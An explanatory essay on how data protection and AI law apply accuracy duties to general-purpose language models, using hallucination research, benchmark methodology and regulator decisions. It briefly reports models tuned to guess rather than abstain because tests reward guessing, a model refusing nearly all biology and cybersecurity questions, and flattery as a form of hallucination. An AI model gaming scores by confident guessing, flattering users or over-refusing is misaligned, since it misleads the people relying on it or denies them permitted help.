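# Accuracy duties for general-purpose AI models whose uses their developers cannot foresee

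## What is a duty of accuracy, and why does it depend on purpose?

A duty of accuracy is a legal obligation to ensure that information, or the output of an AI system, is correct enough for its purpose. Data protection laws have contained such a duty for personal data since the 1970s, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds one for AI systems in certain sensitive uses. Under both, the accuracy required depends on what the information or system is for. This causes little difficulty when an organisation builds a tool for a single job, but considerable difficulty for a general-purpose model, meaning an AI model that can perform many distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products.

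Suppose that three firms use the same general-purpose language model. A game studio drafts plots with it, a utility company summarises customer complaints, and a lender prepares notes on the creditworthiness of loan applicants. At all three firms, the model produces the same false sentence, which says that a real woman stopped paying her electricity bills in 2023. At the studio, the sentence is a plot idea, and nobody believes it. At the utility, it goes into her file, and the next employee who reads it thinks she owes the company money. The lender may reject her loan application because of it.

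The studio and the utility come from *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a consultation that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened in April 2024. The ICO's summary of the replies, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, reports that some creative-industry respondents doubted the studio's case was harmless because they feared that invented material would misrepresent real artists, while a law firm answered that nobody presents such material as fact. Both can be right, because the sentence does no harm as an idea in a writer's draft, but its use changes if the studio ships a game with a recognisable neighbour in it.

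### The actors, and the difference between a model and a system

The developer is the organisation that trains a general-purpose model and releases it. A downstream developer builds its own product on someone else's model. A deployer uses such a product in its own work or offers it to its customers, as the utility and the lender do. The end user, such as a complaints clerk or a loan officer, types the request or reads the answer. The woman mentioned in the false sentence has none of these roles. One company can have several at once, as a developer does when it runs its own public chatbot.

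The AI Act uses slightly different terms. Article 3 defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The developer and the downstream developer are therefore both providers, the first of a model and the second of a system.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. For present-day neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles,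 makes much the same distinction. The lender's system might contain the model, instructions for writing credit notes, a connection to the applicants' files, a filter and a screen. The model's developer may have supplied only the model, but all of these parts affect how often the notes are right.

Courts have already had to decide which side of this line a fault falls on. Sun and colleagues describe the AlienChat dispute in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the output. A false credit note raises the same question, since the model may have produced the falsehood on its own or the lender may have connected the model to the wrong file.

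### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A developer trains a language model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters until the probabilities it assigns to possible next words resemble the patterns in that text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often to reduce false statements. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely next word or word fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. This procedure does not itself check whether the finished sentence is true, although many systems add a web search or a database.

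A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none was correct.

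Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Anyone who has a language model can use it as a sorter, by accepting every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If the sorter often goes wrong, the model must often go wrong when it generates text as well. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

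where the sorter faces an even mix of valid statements and random errors, |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both subtracted terms are small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to sort it. Birthdays follow none, and a model whose training text contained a date once or never has nothing to go on. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

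This bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A developer therefore cannot meet a duty of accuracy just by cleaning its data, although dirty data would make matters worse. The bound most affects people like those in the utility's and the lender's files, most of whom the training text will mention rarely or not at all. A summary can also contradict the document it is meant to summarize.

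A model that always answered "I don't know" would make none of these errors, so hallucination is not mathematically inevitable. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence largely to how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers tune their models to do well on the tests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

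Readers get little warning when a model's answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only a little better than chance (0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best current systems. For a loan officer, the weak signal is more troubling than the error rates, because it makes it hard to know which notes to check.

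### Two meanings of accuracy

Lawyers and engineers use "accuracy" to mean different things. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) distinguishes the two meanings. Data protection accuracy is the legal requirement that personal data be correct and, where necessary, up to date, judged against the purpose for which the data is processed. Statistical accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct on a defined task. Engineers usually measure it using test cases with known answers.

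Suppose the utility tests its summaries on 1,000 complaints and finds 990 of them correct. A statistical accuracy of 99% may well be good enough for the task. But one of the ten incorrect summaries states that a customer threatened a technician, when the technician threatened her. The data about this customer are inaccurate regardless of how many other summaries are correct, and the utility has to correct or erase the entry.

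A lender can land in the opposite position. Its forecasts of who will miss a payment may often be wrong without making its records inaccurate, provided that the records mark each forecast as what the ICO calls a "statistically informed guess" and not as a fact about the applicant. Poor forecasts can still break the separate data protection principle of fairness, under which the system must be statistically accurate enough for the lender's purposes. (The ICO has had this guidance under review since a new UK data act became law in June 2025.)

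### Purpose in the two laws

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, trace this principle through national laws of the 1970s, the OECD's privacy principles of 1980 and the EU's first data protection directive of 1995, and find that its content has hardly changed. The principle aims to protect people from being misrepresented through their data and from the consequences.

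In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that the accuracy of data depends on why the data were collected. A wrong answer in an exam script is accurate personal data, because the script exists to show what the candidate knew. Correcting the answer in the file would make the record inaccurate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius infer that purpose must also determine how much accuracy the law requires. They note that a sequenced genome with a few errors per million data points is accurate enough to identify a person. They suggest judging what counts as a reasonable step by weighing the harm an error could do to the person against the cost of preventing it. On that approach, the studio and the lender would owe very different amounts of care over the same sentence.

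Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, meaning those in the Act's listed sensitive uses or regulated products, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle. Article 15 does not mention purpose, but Article 8 requires providers to take a system's intended purpose into account when meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, and Recital 74 ties the appropriate level of accuracy directly to that purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Of the three firms, only the lender is likely to run a high-risk system, because assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the listed uses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirement takes effect for those uses on 2 December 2027, so even the lender has some time.

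### The problem

Put these rules together with a general-purpose model and a short argument follows:

1. The accuracy that the law requires depends on the use.
2. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know the use.
3. So the developer cannot know what accuracy the law requires of it.

Technology companies, creative industries and financial firms all broadly accepted the first step in their replies to the ICO, though only 25 organisations replied. They disagreed about what follows from the second. Generative AI developers told the ICO that deployers and end users are chiefly responsible for accurate outputs, because they "solely define the purpose". A respondent from the financial sector agreed that developers cannot foresee every use, but still held them primarily accountable for the quality of the output. That reply exposes a gap in the argument, since a developer may owe some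 duty of accuracy even if it cannot know the exact standard.

The second step is also too strong. Anyone who releases a chatbot to the public can expect people to ask it about other people. A developer that lets customers reach its model only through its own servers can watch some of what they do with it, while one that publishes the model for download mostly cannot. But developers lack a full list of the uses, and any assurance that people will keep to the ones they had in mind.

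In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation about her, along with links to fake news articles (Nusca, 2025). Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, and that the model was not "meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use". According to TechCrunch, Google had seen non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its web tool for building applications. It removed Gemma from AI Studio but continued to supply it to developers, who can build it into their own products. Google's statement of purpose had not prevented people from using Gemma for factual questions, and it did not make the false answer more accurate.

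The AI Act invites a similar dispute over the words "intended purpose". CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that a provider could say it never designed its system for a high-risk use and merely failed to prevent one, in which case most of the responsibility should pass to the deployer. A regulator could answer that the provider made the high-risk use part of the intended purpose by permitting it in the terms of use.

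Lawmakers and regulators can respond in three ways. The first is to give the developer a duty that does not depend on use, such as measuring and disclosing how often its model is wrong on stated tasks, or answering for any false statement that damages someone's reputation. The second is to place the duty on whoever chooses the use. This is usually the deployer, which knows what the output is for but generally did not train the model and may be unable to test it properly. The third is to leave the trained model unchanged and control its outputs with filters, source checks or refusals to answer, in the hope of stopping the sentence about the unpaid bills before it reaches anyone's file.

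## Why can a general-purpose model not be given one accuracy figure?

If a law requires developers to disclose how often their models are wrong, they need a figure to report. For a tool with one job, that figure is its statistical accuracy on the job, but for a general-purpose model, someone must first choose a task, a set of test questions, a rule for marking the answers and a system through which the model receives the questions. Each choice can change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between two competing models' scores.

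### One test, several figures

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed ambiguous ones. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The model under test has no search tool and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

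If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the researchers calculate:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, divided by the number that it answered wrongly, answered only partially or did not answer.

In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, the leading model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. Those two numbers imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. When it failed to find the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one roughly 57% of the time, which is its hallucination rate. A salesperson could quote the accuracy and a critic the hallucination rate, and both would be describing the model truthfully.

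Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. So a low rate does not necessarily mean that a model knows much, because a model can also get a low rate by declining to answer. A model that declined every question would score zero on all three measures, and in 2025 an index of zero would have ranked fourth out of 36 models.

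The index also depends on a judgement about use, because subtracting one point for each wrong answer treats the harm of a wrong answer as equal to the benefit of a right one. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then rise from 0 to 25, while the model that answered nothing would stay at 0. The game studio might want no penalty and the lender might want one of several hundred points, but Artificial Analysis had to pick a single value for all users.

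### What counts as an error

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had to decide how to mark AI answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of all answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information.

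The error rate for the same answers is 20% if only factual errors count and 45% if poor sourcing and other faults count too. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. A test that ignored sources would probably have shown a much smaller gap between Gemini and the others.

The EBU and BBC reported improvements since an earlier BBC study but warned against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the later study covered many publishers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing these results in July 2026. The companies have released newer models since the tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to current performance.

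Even a long list of faults can leave some out. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend subtle legitimacy to conspiracy theories. An assessor who checked only the facts would give such an answer full marks.

### Subjects, tasks and test questions

No model led in every subject in the first results from Jackson and colleagues, published in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper variant, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so a scientific laboratory that chose by overall rank would have passed over a good candidate.

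The differences between tasks are larger. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current leader, on tests that included these four:

| Test | What the model has to do | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands into a computer | 91.4% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall specialist facts | 67.2% |
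| SciCode | Write code for scientific research problems | 62.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 59.1% |

On these tests the model's error rate runs from under 9% to over 40%, and none of them involves summarising a complaint or writing a credit note. Artificial Analysis combines tests into a single "Intelligence Index", but it has to choose how much each one counts. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Within those quarters, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. The company presents the index as a way to compare models and cautions that it may not apply directly to every use.

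Test questions also change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that cannot keep pace with the models they measure. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 39% in November 2025. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a new version without the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. If a law had required an index of at least 40 on this test, some models could have become unlawful because a private company revised its questions.

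### The system around the model

Developers often let customers choose how much computation a model uses on a question. Claude Fable 5.1 has five such settings, and Artificial Analysis found that its score on the Intelligence Index ranged from 58 at the lowest to 66 at the highest. A deployer that chooses a lower setting to save money gets a less accurate system than the headline figure indicates.

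Sometimes a second model supplies some of the answers. When a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its June tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly on scientific questions, and counted the older model's answers towards the score. deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for the same model, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a hospital and a bank would have very different experiences of it.

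A model's score also depends on how its answers are graded. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers for several of its tests, which raised scores slightly.

For a member of the public, the product matters more than the model's name. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot and a search summary may both use a language model, but each has its own instructions and its own way of finding sources.

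### When a person uses the model

The largest gap between a test score and performance in use appears in a medical experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had prepared. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that could use any source.

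The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the loss occurred in the conversation. A model tested alone received the whole scenario, but participants often typed only some of the symptoms. GPT-4o's replies still included a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but they also included wrong ones, and participants often failed to pick out the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar terms, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room, while the other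 was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so 34.5% is not a reliable estimate for today's chatbots. But more medical knowledge could not have closed most of this gap, because the models already scored close to 95% on naming conditions by themselves. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with a language model playing the patients, and these simulations did not predict how badly real people would do. A developer could therefore have run both a knowledge test and a simulated trial, disclosed the results honestly, and still given a health service the wrong idea of how well its patients would do with the model.

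### What a 4% error rate costs

Suppose the studio, the utility and the lender all saw the same error rate. Each produces 10,000 outputs, and 4% of them, or 400, contain a false statement. Each output, right or wrong, saves the firm €2 of staff time, or €20,000 in total. The error costs below are invented, but their order is realistic. After an error, the studio's writer discards a silly plot idea, the utility has to investigate and apologise, and the lender wrongly turns away an applicant, who then pays more for a loan elsewhere.

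| Firm | Cost of one error | Cost of 400 errors | Saving minus cost | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game studio | €0.50 | €200 | €19,800 | None |
| Utility | €20 | €8,000 | €12,000 | 10% |
| Lender | €1,500 | €600,000 | −€580,000 | 0.13% |

The break-even error rate is the saving per output divided by the cost of an error. For the utility, €2 / €20 gives 10%, so a 4% error rate is acceptable. For the lender, €2 / €1,500 gives about 0.13%, so 4% is thirty times too high. The studio has no break-even rate because an error costs it less than an output saves.

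The answer also depends on whose costs count. If the lender bears only €50 of the €1,500 and the applicant bears the rest, a lender that looks only at its own accounts has a break-even rate of €2 / €50, or 4%, and would consider the model just good enough. A legal duty of accuracy matters most here, because the applicant bears nearly all the cost and has no say in the choice of model.

Loan officers could check the notes, but they would have to catch about 387 of the 400 errors to bring the rate down to 0.13%, and the time spent checking would reduce the saving. Most wrong answers contain no hedge that might alert them. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) suggest in *Beyond Accuracy* that better models may make errors harder to catch. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a system that is usually right earns more trust than it deserves, and people stop checking it. Their argument is conceptual,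 and they do not measure how far checking declines. If they are right, halving the number of errors will not halve the harm, because readers will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### Training data and the missing ground truth

If no single figure describes the accuracy of a model's outputs, a regulator might look at its training data instead. In its 2024 consultation, the ICO proposed that developers should know whether their training data contains accurate and up-to-date facts, historical information, inferences, opinions or AI-generated information about people, and should curate the data accordingly.

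Respondents, including a large generative AI developer, objected that nobody could verify the personal data in a training set, because there is no "ground truth" to check it against. The ICO uses this term for content that trusted sources can verify. A developer would have to compare each statement with its source and then establish that the source was correct. If someone writes in a forum post that a named woman never pays her bills, the developer can confirm that the post exists, but not that the claim is true, because it has no access to her bank account. The respondents added that keeping only accurate personal data would make the training text less diverse and the model worse.

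Creative firms, financial firms and a media organisation replied that outsiders could not judge the data because developers disclose so little about it. Some researchers and academics recommended independent audits.

The ICO accepted that checking data against a ground truth has limits, but it did not accept that this makes the accuracy of training data irrelevant. It said that accurate data "can constrain the margin of error" even though it will not stop hallucination. It still expects developers to understand how accurate their training data is and to be open about it.

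Both sides have a point, because false statements about people arise in several ways. A model may repeat a falsehood that appeared many times in its training text, and removing that falsehood makes the error less likely. It may also invent a rarely mentioned fact, such as a birthday, which cleaning the text does not prevent. Li and colleagues describe another error, in which a model merges separate pieces of information into one misleading account. For example, if two women share a name and only one stopped paying her bills, a model could combine true articles about each of them into a false statement about the other. A fact can also be true when the developer collects it and false a year later. Finally, a model may misread a complaint that a clerk has just pasted in, an error that need not come from the training data.

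The ICO's summary contains no estimate of how far better data would narrow the margin of error, and the developers it cites do not quantify the damage that filtering would do. The dispute is smaller than it looks, because a developer can know that a source is a gossip forum and not a court register without verifying each sentence, and most of the ICO's categories concern the kind of information, not its truth. A developer could reasonably say that it cannot check every claim about every person, but it would find it harder to explain why it cannot say how much of its data comes from gossip forums.

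The shortage of ground truth affects testing as well as training. As Li and colleagues point out, accuracy often means agreement with a predetermined set of correct answers, so testers can measure it only where such a set exists. AA-Omniscience uses facts from authoritative publications. Those publications would not normally cover whether a particular woman paid her electricity bill in 2023, so a model could answer every question on the test correctly and still say false things about her.

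### What a developer can measure without knowing the use

A developer can still measure some abilities that matter in many uses, such as factual recall. Tests like AA-Omniscience measure recall with questions the model must answer without reference material. The results are most relevant to a public chatbot that answers from memory, and less relevant to the utility, whose system gives the model the complaint it has to summarise.

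The utility needs faithfulness, meaning that an output neither adds to a supplied text nor contradicts it. Artificial Analysis measures this in a test run with Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The test has 120 tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. In each task, a model reads the documents in a legal case and writes a memo, summary or similar work. A second model lists statements that contradict the documents, cite passages that do not exist, or have no basis in the file. A third model checks each listed statement and removes any that were flagged on weak grounds. If even one serious hallucination remains, the whole task scores zero.

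An output can be faithful to its source without being true. A summary that repeats a customer's false accusation against a technician is faithful to her complaint, but it becomes inaccurate if the utility records the accusation as fact. The Harvey check does not examine whether the statutes and court decisions in a memo are correct. The test also has only five tasks in each area of law, so its result for any one area is at best a rough indication.

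A developer can also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its record. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers, about 900 should be right. To summarise calibration over a whole test, researchers commonly sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |share correct in group g − average confidence in group g|

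Here N is the total number of answers and n_g is the number in group g. If 700 of the 1,000 answers are right, the error is |0.70 − 0.90|, or 20 percentage points. Good calibration is useful to almost any deployer, and a system can use it to answer only when its confidence is above a chosen level.

Even calibration depends on the questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions about people and about chemistry, and the model is 80% confident in every answer. If it gets 70% of the questions about people right and 90% of those about chemistry, its overall accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is zero. But the lender asks only about people, and on those questions the model would be overconfident by 10 percentage points. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing results for each subject separately, along with the model's version, settings and tools, and the marking rule.

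The ICO wants people to use models in ways that suit the level of statistical accuracy "that the developer knows them to have". Recall, faithfulness and calibration scores would help the lender decide which models to examine further. They could not establish that a model makes fewer than 13 errors in 10,000 credit notes. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to check about 2,250 representative notes and find no errors. The developer cannot do this because it does not have the lender's files.

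## What does data protection law ask of a developer who does not know the uses?

The GDPR places the duty of accuracy on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A developer is the controller when it trains a model on text about real people. It is much less clear whether the developer is still a controller when a lender uses that model to write a credit note. The developer's duty depends on how far its role as controller extends and on whose purpose sets the standard of accuracy, and regulators disagree about both.

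### The accuracy principle and the right to rectification

The accuracy principle obliges a controller to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for its purposes, and Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Article 16 gives the person concerned the right to have inaccurate data about her rectified without undue delay and, "taking into account the purposes of the processing", to have incomplete data completed. The utility's customer could demand the removal of the sentence about unpaid bills. If she had withheld one payment because the company billed the wrong flat, she could also insist that her file mention the mistake.

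In *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a wrong exam answer as accurate data, but added that a script could still contain inaccurate data, for example if the examiners mixed up two candidates' papers. A wrong answer that is accurate data about the candidate who wrote it would then be inaccurate in the other candidate's file.

*Deldits*, decided in March 2025, concerned an Iranian refugee whom Hungary's asylum authority had registered as female. He identified as a man and asked the authority to correct the entry under Article 16, enclosing medical certificates. The authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone gender reassignment surgery. The Court held that the accuracy of the entry depended on why the authority had collected it. If the aim was to identify him, the entry should record the gender he lived in, not the one assigned to him at birth. The authority could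 ask for reasonable evidence but could not require proof of surgery.

A court can find out why an asylum authority keeps a register, but the purpose of a sentence in a training set is harder to identify. A developer could argue that it uses the text to teach a model the patterns of language, and that a false sentence about a woman's electricity bills serves this purpose about as well as a true one. If the law considered only that purpose, the developer would have almost nothing to correct.

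### Who controls what

The developer is the controller at the training stage because it chooses which text to collect and what to do with it. If it runs a public chatbot on the finished model, it also controls much of what happens when someone asks a question. The utility decides to summarise complaints and keep the summaries in customers' files, so it is the controller of those summaries even though it used another company's model to write them. The developer may then be a "processor", which handles data only on the utility's instructions, or a joint controller, if the two companies decide on the purposes and means together.

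In a separate call for evidence, the ICO suggested that developers and deployers often share objectives and influence over the processing, and so are more likely to be joint controllers than controller and processor. The ICO's *Executive summary* of the consultation series confirms that it kept this view. The distinction matters to the woman in the utility's file because, if the two are joint controllers, she can exercise her rights against either.

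A developer that publishes its model for download may never see a prompt or an output. After the release, it processes no personal data through the model unless the model itself contains some, and the GDPR imposes no accuracy duty on manufacturers as such. Recital 78 says only that producers of software and services "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. This is rather odd, because the developer that gives up all control over its model also knows least about how people will use it.

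### The ICO's rule for known and unknown uses

In its 2024 call for evidence on accuracy, the ICO said that the deployer must first establish what its application is for and check with the developer that the model suits that purpose. No one can decide whether the outputs have to be accurate until this is done. The more an application contributes to decisions about people, or the more its users rely on it for information rather than inspiration, the more accuracy should count in its design and testing.

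A developer's responsibility depends on what it knows about its model's uses. The ICO thought that developers often know and control how others will use their models, and that they should then curate the training data to be accurate enough for that use. It was uneasy about developers that take text from social media and give more weight to posts with high engagement, and it asked how they could reconcile this with the legal duty of accuracy. A popular post about a neighbour's debts is poor training material for a model that writes credit notes, though it suits one that writes lively dialogue.

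The ICO wrote that, to meet their data protection accuracy obligations, developers who cannot envisage all the uses of a model should communicate the limits of its accuracy "clearly, transparently and concisely" to deployers and end users. It also expected them to keep an insufficiently accurate model out of uses that need accuracy, for instance through contract terms or by analysing how customers use the model when they access it through the developer's servers. Firms that offer an application to the public should explain its statistical accuracy, monitor how people use it, label its outputs, and find out whether users understand the information they receive.

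Under this approach, a developer can supply an inaccurate model and still comply with the accuracy principle if it is honest about the model's limits and tries to stop unsuitable uses. A company can do this without knowing who its customers' customers are. The approach also makes the developer's duty of accuracy closer to a duty to warn and supervise.

### What the consultation changed

Twenty-five organisations replied to the ICO, including eight from the creative industries, three trade or membership bodies and three financial firms. Only nine used the survey. The ICO reported in December 2024 that four of these (44%) agreed with its analysis and another four were unsure. The other organisations sent emails, and the percentages do not include their views. One industry group sided with developers in the dispute over whether developers or deployers are chiefly responsible, arguing that deployers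 may understand a model's purpose better.

A law firm criticized the ICO's solution, arguing that developers may put fewer resources into making their models accurate if communication and disclaimers are enough for compliance. A warning costs almost nothing and covers every use, while better accuracy costs money and largely benefits people who are not the developer's customers. Competition may still push developers to improve, since a lender will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. But the woman with the electricity bill does not choose the model, and a studio that wants plot ideas will not pay for accuracy that protects her.

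Some technology companies made the opposite complaint, that disclosing too much placed unrealistic expectations on developers that may have no relationship with the end user. One developer said that it could not always monitor what users typed or published. ITIF's *Comments to the ICO on the Accuracy of Training Data* (2024), from a think tank's data policy centre, asked the ICO to recognise measures of performance other than statistical accuracy. It also asked the ICO to narrow what developers must disclose about reliability, to avoid confusing people.

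The ICO's position remained "largely the same". Creative and technology respondents had both asked for examples of adequate warnings and tests, which the ICO said it would consider for later guidance. It had received little evidence on whether the technical safeguards work. It was stricter about licences and terms of use in another part of the series, on the lawful basis for training on text from the web. Developers that rely on these documents must show that they contain effective data protection requirements and that customers meet them. If the ICO applied the same test to accuracy, a bare disclaimer would not be enough, and the law firm's objection would be much weaker.

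Li and colleagues, who also responded to the consultation, raise the more basic objection that data protection authorities, including those in the UK, Sweden and Belgium, rely too heavily on accuracy to remedy hallucination. They count flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus as hallucinations, and a model can produce any of these without stating a false fact. They accept that developers should keep improving accuracy, but want regulators to add other protections, such as models that express uncertainty, more transparency, and oversight by several kinds of institution.

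The criticism is fair when a regulator relies on test scores. It is weaker against the GDPR, because Article 16 also lets people complete an account that is true but misleading. They can use this right only if they learn that the account exists.

### Is a warning enough?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In its preliminary report of May 2024, the taskforce accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide factually accurate information. It said the accuracy principle still applies, because people are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as fact, including answers about individuals. The taskforce wrote that OpenAI should tell users that the text may be biased or made up, but that such warnings are not enough to comply with the principle.

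The taskforce and the ICO disagree directly over nearly identical legal wording. For a developer that does not know the uses, the ICO treats clear communication as the way to meet the duty of accuracy, while the taskforce treats it as a separate duty of transparency and holds that the developer must still meet the duty of accuracy. The taskforce did not say what else a developer would have to do, or whether a control such as a filter would be enough.

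The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) went into more detail. The federal regulator published it in May with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The investigation examined ChatGPT as it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI has since retired. Canadian federal law requires personal information to be "as accurate, complete, and up-to-date as is necessary for the purposes" it will serve, so the regulators faced the same difficulty as their European colleagues.

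OpenAI told the regulators that its general purpose was to develop and deploy models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. By that standard, a fluent but false biography would be accurate enough. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allowed people to do. Its policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and finance without human review, but not from using ChatGPT to support those decisions. Anyone could also ask it for a person's biography. The regulators did not need a complete list of uses, because a false statement could do serious harm in some of the uses OpenAI permitted.

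They then asked how accurate the models were when they described people. OpenAI had run nine internal evaluations in areas such as history, mathematics and code. GPT-4 was right about 70 to 80% of the time, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. OpenAI said it had not designed these tests to assess personal information. It also cited an outside study that found a hallucination rate of 3%, but that study measured how well models summarise a document they are given. OpenAI confirmed it had never assessed the general accuracy of what the two models said about individuals.

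The regulators reasoned that users need to know how accurate the information about people is, so that they can judge whether it is good enough for a wedding speech or for assessing a housing application. They did not demand perfect accuracy or set a minimum score. OpenAI's notices were not prominent enough to help users make that judgment and contained nothing specific about personal information. The company did not clearly or consistently tell users to verify facts, and the models often gave no sources to check them against. The regulators also considered social media and discussion forums poorly suited for training a model that would answer factual questions, since much of what people post there about each other is subjective or biased.

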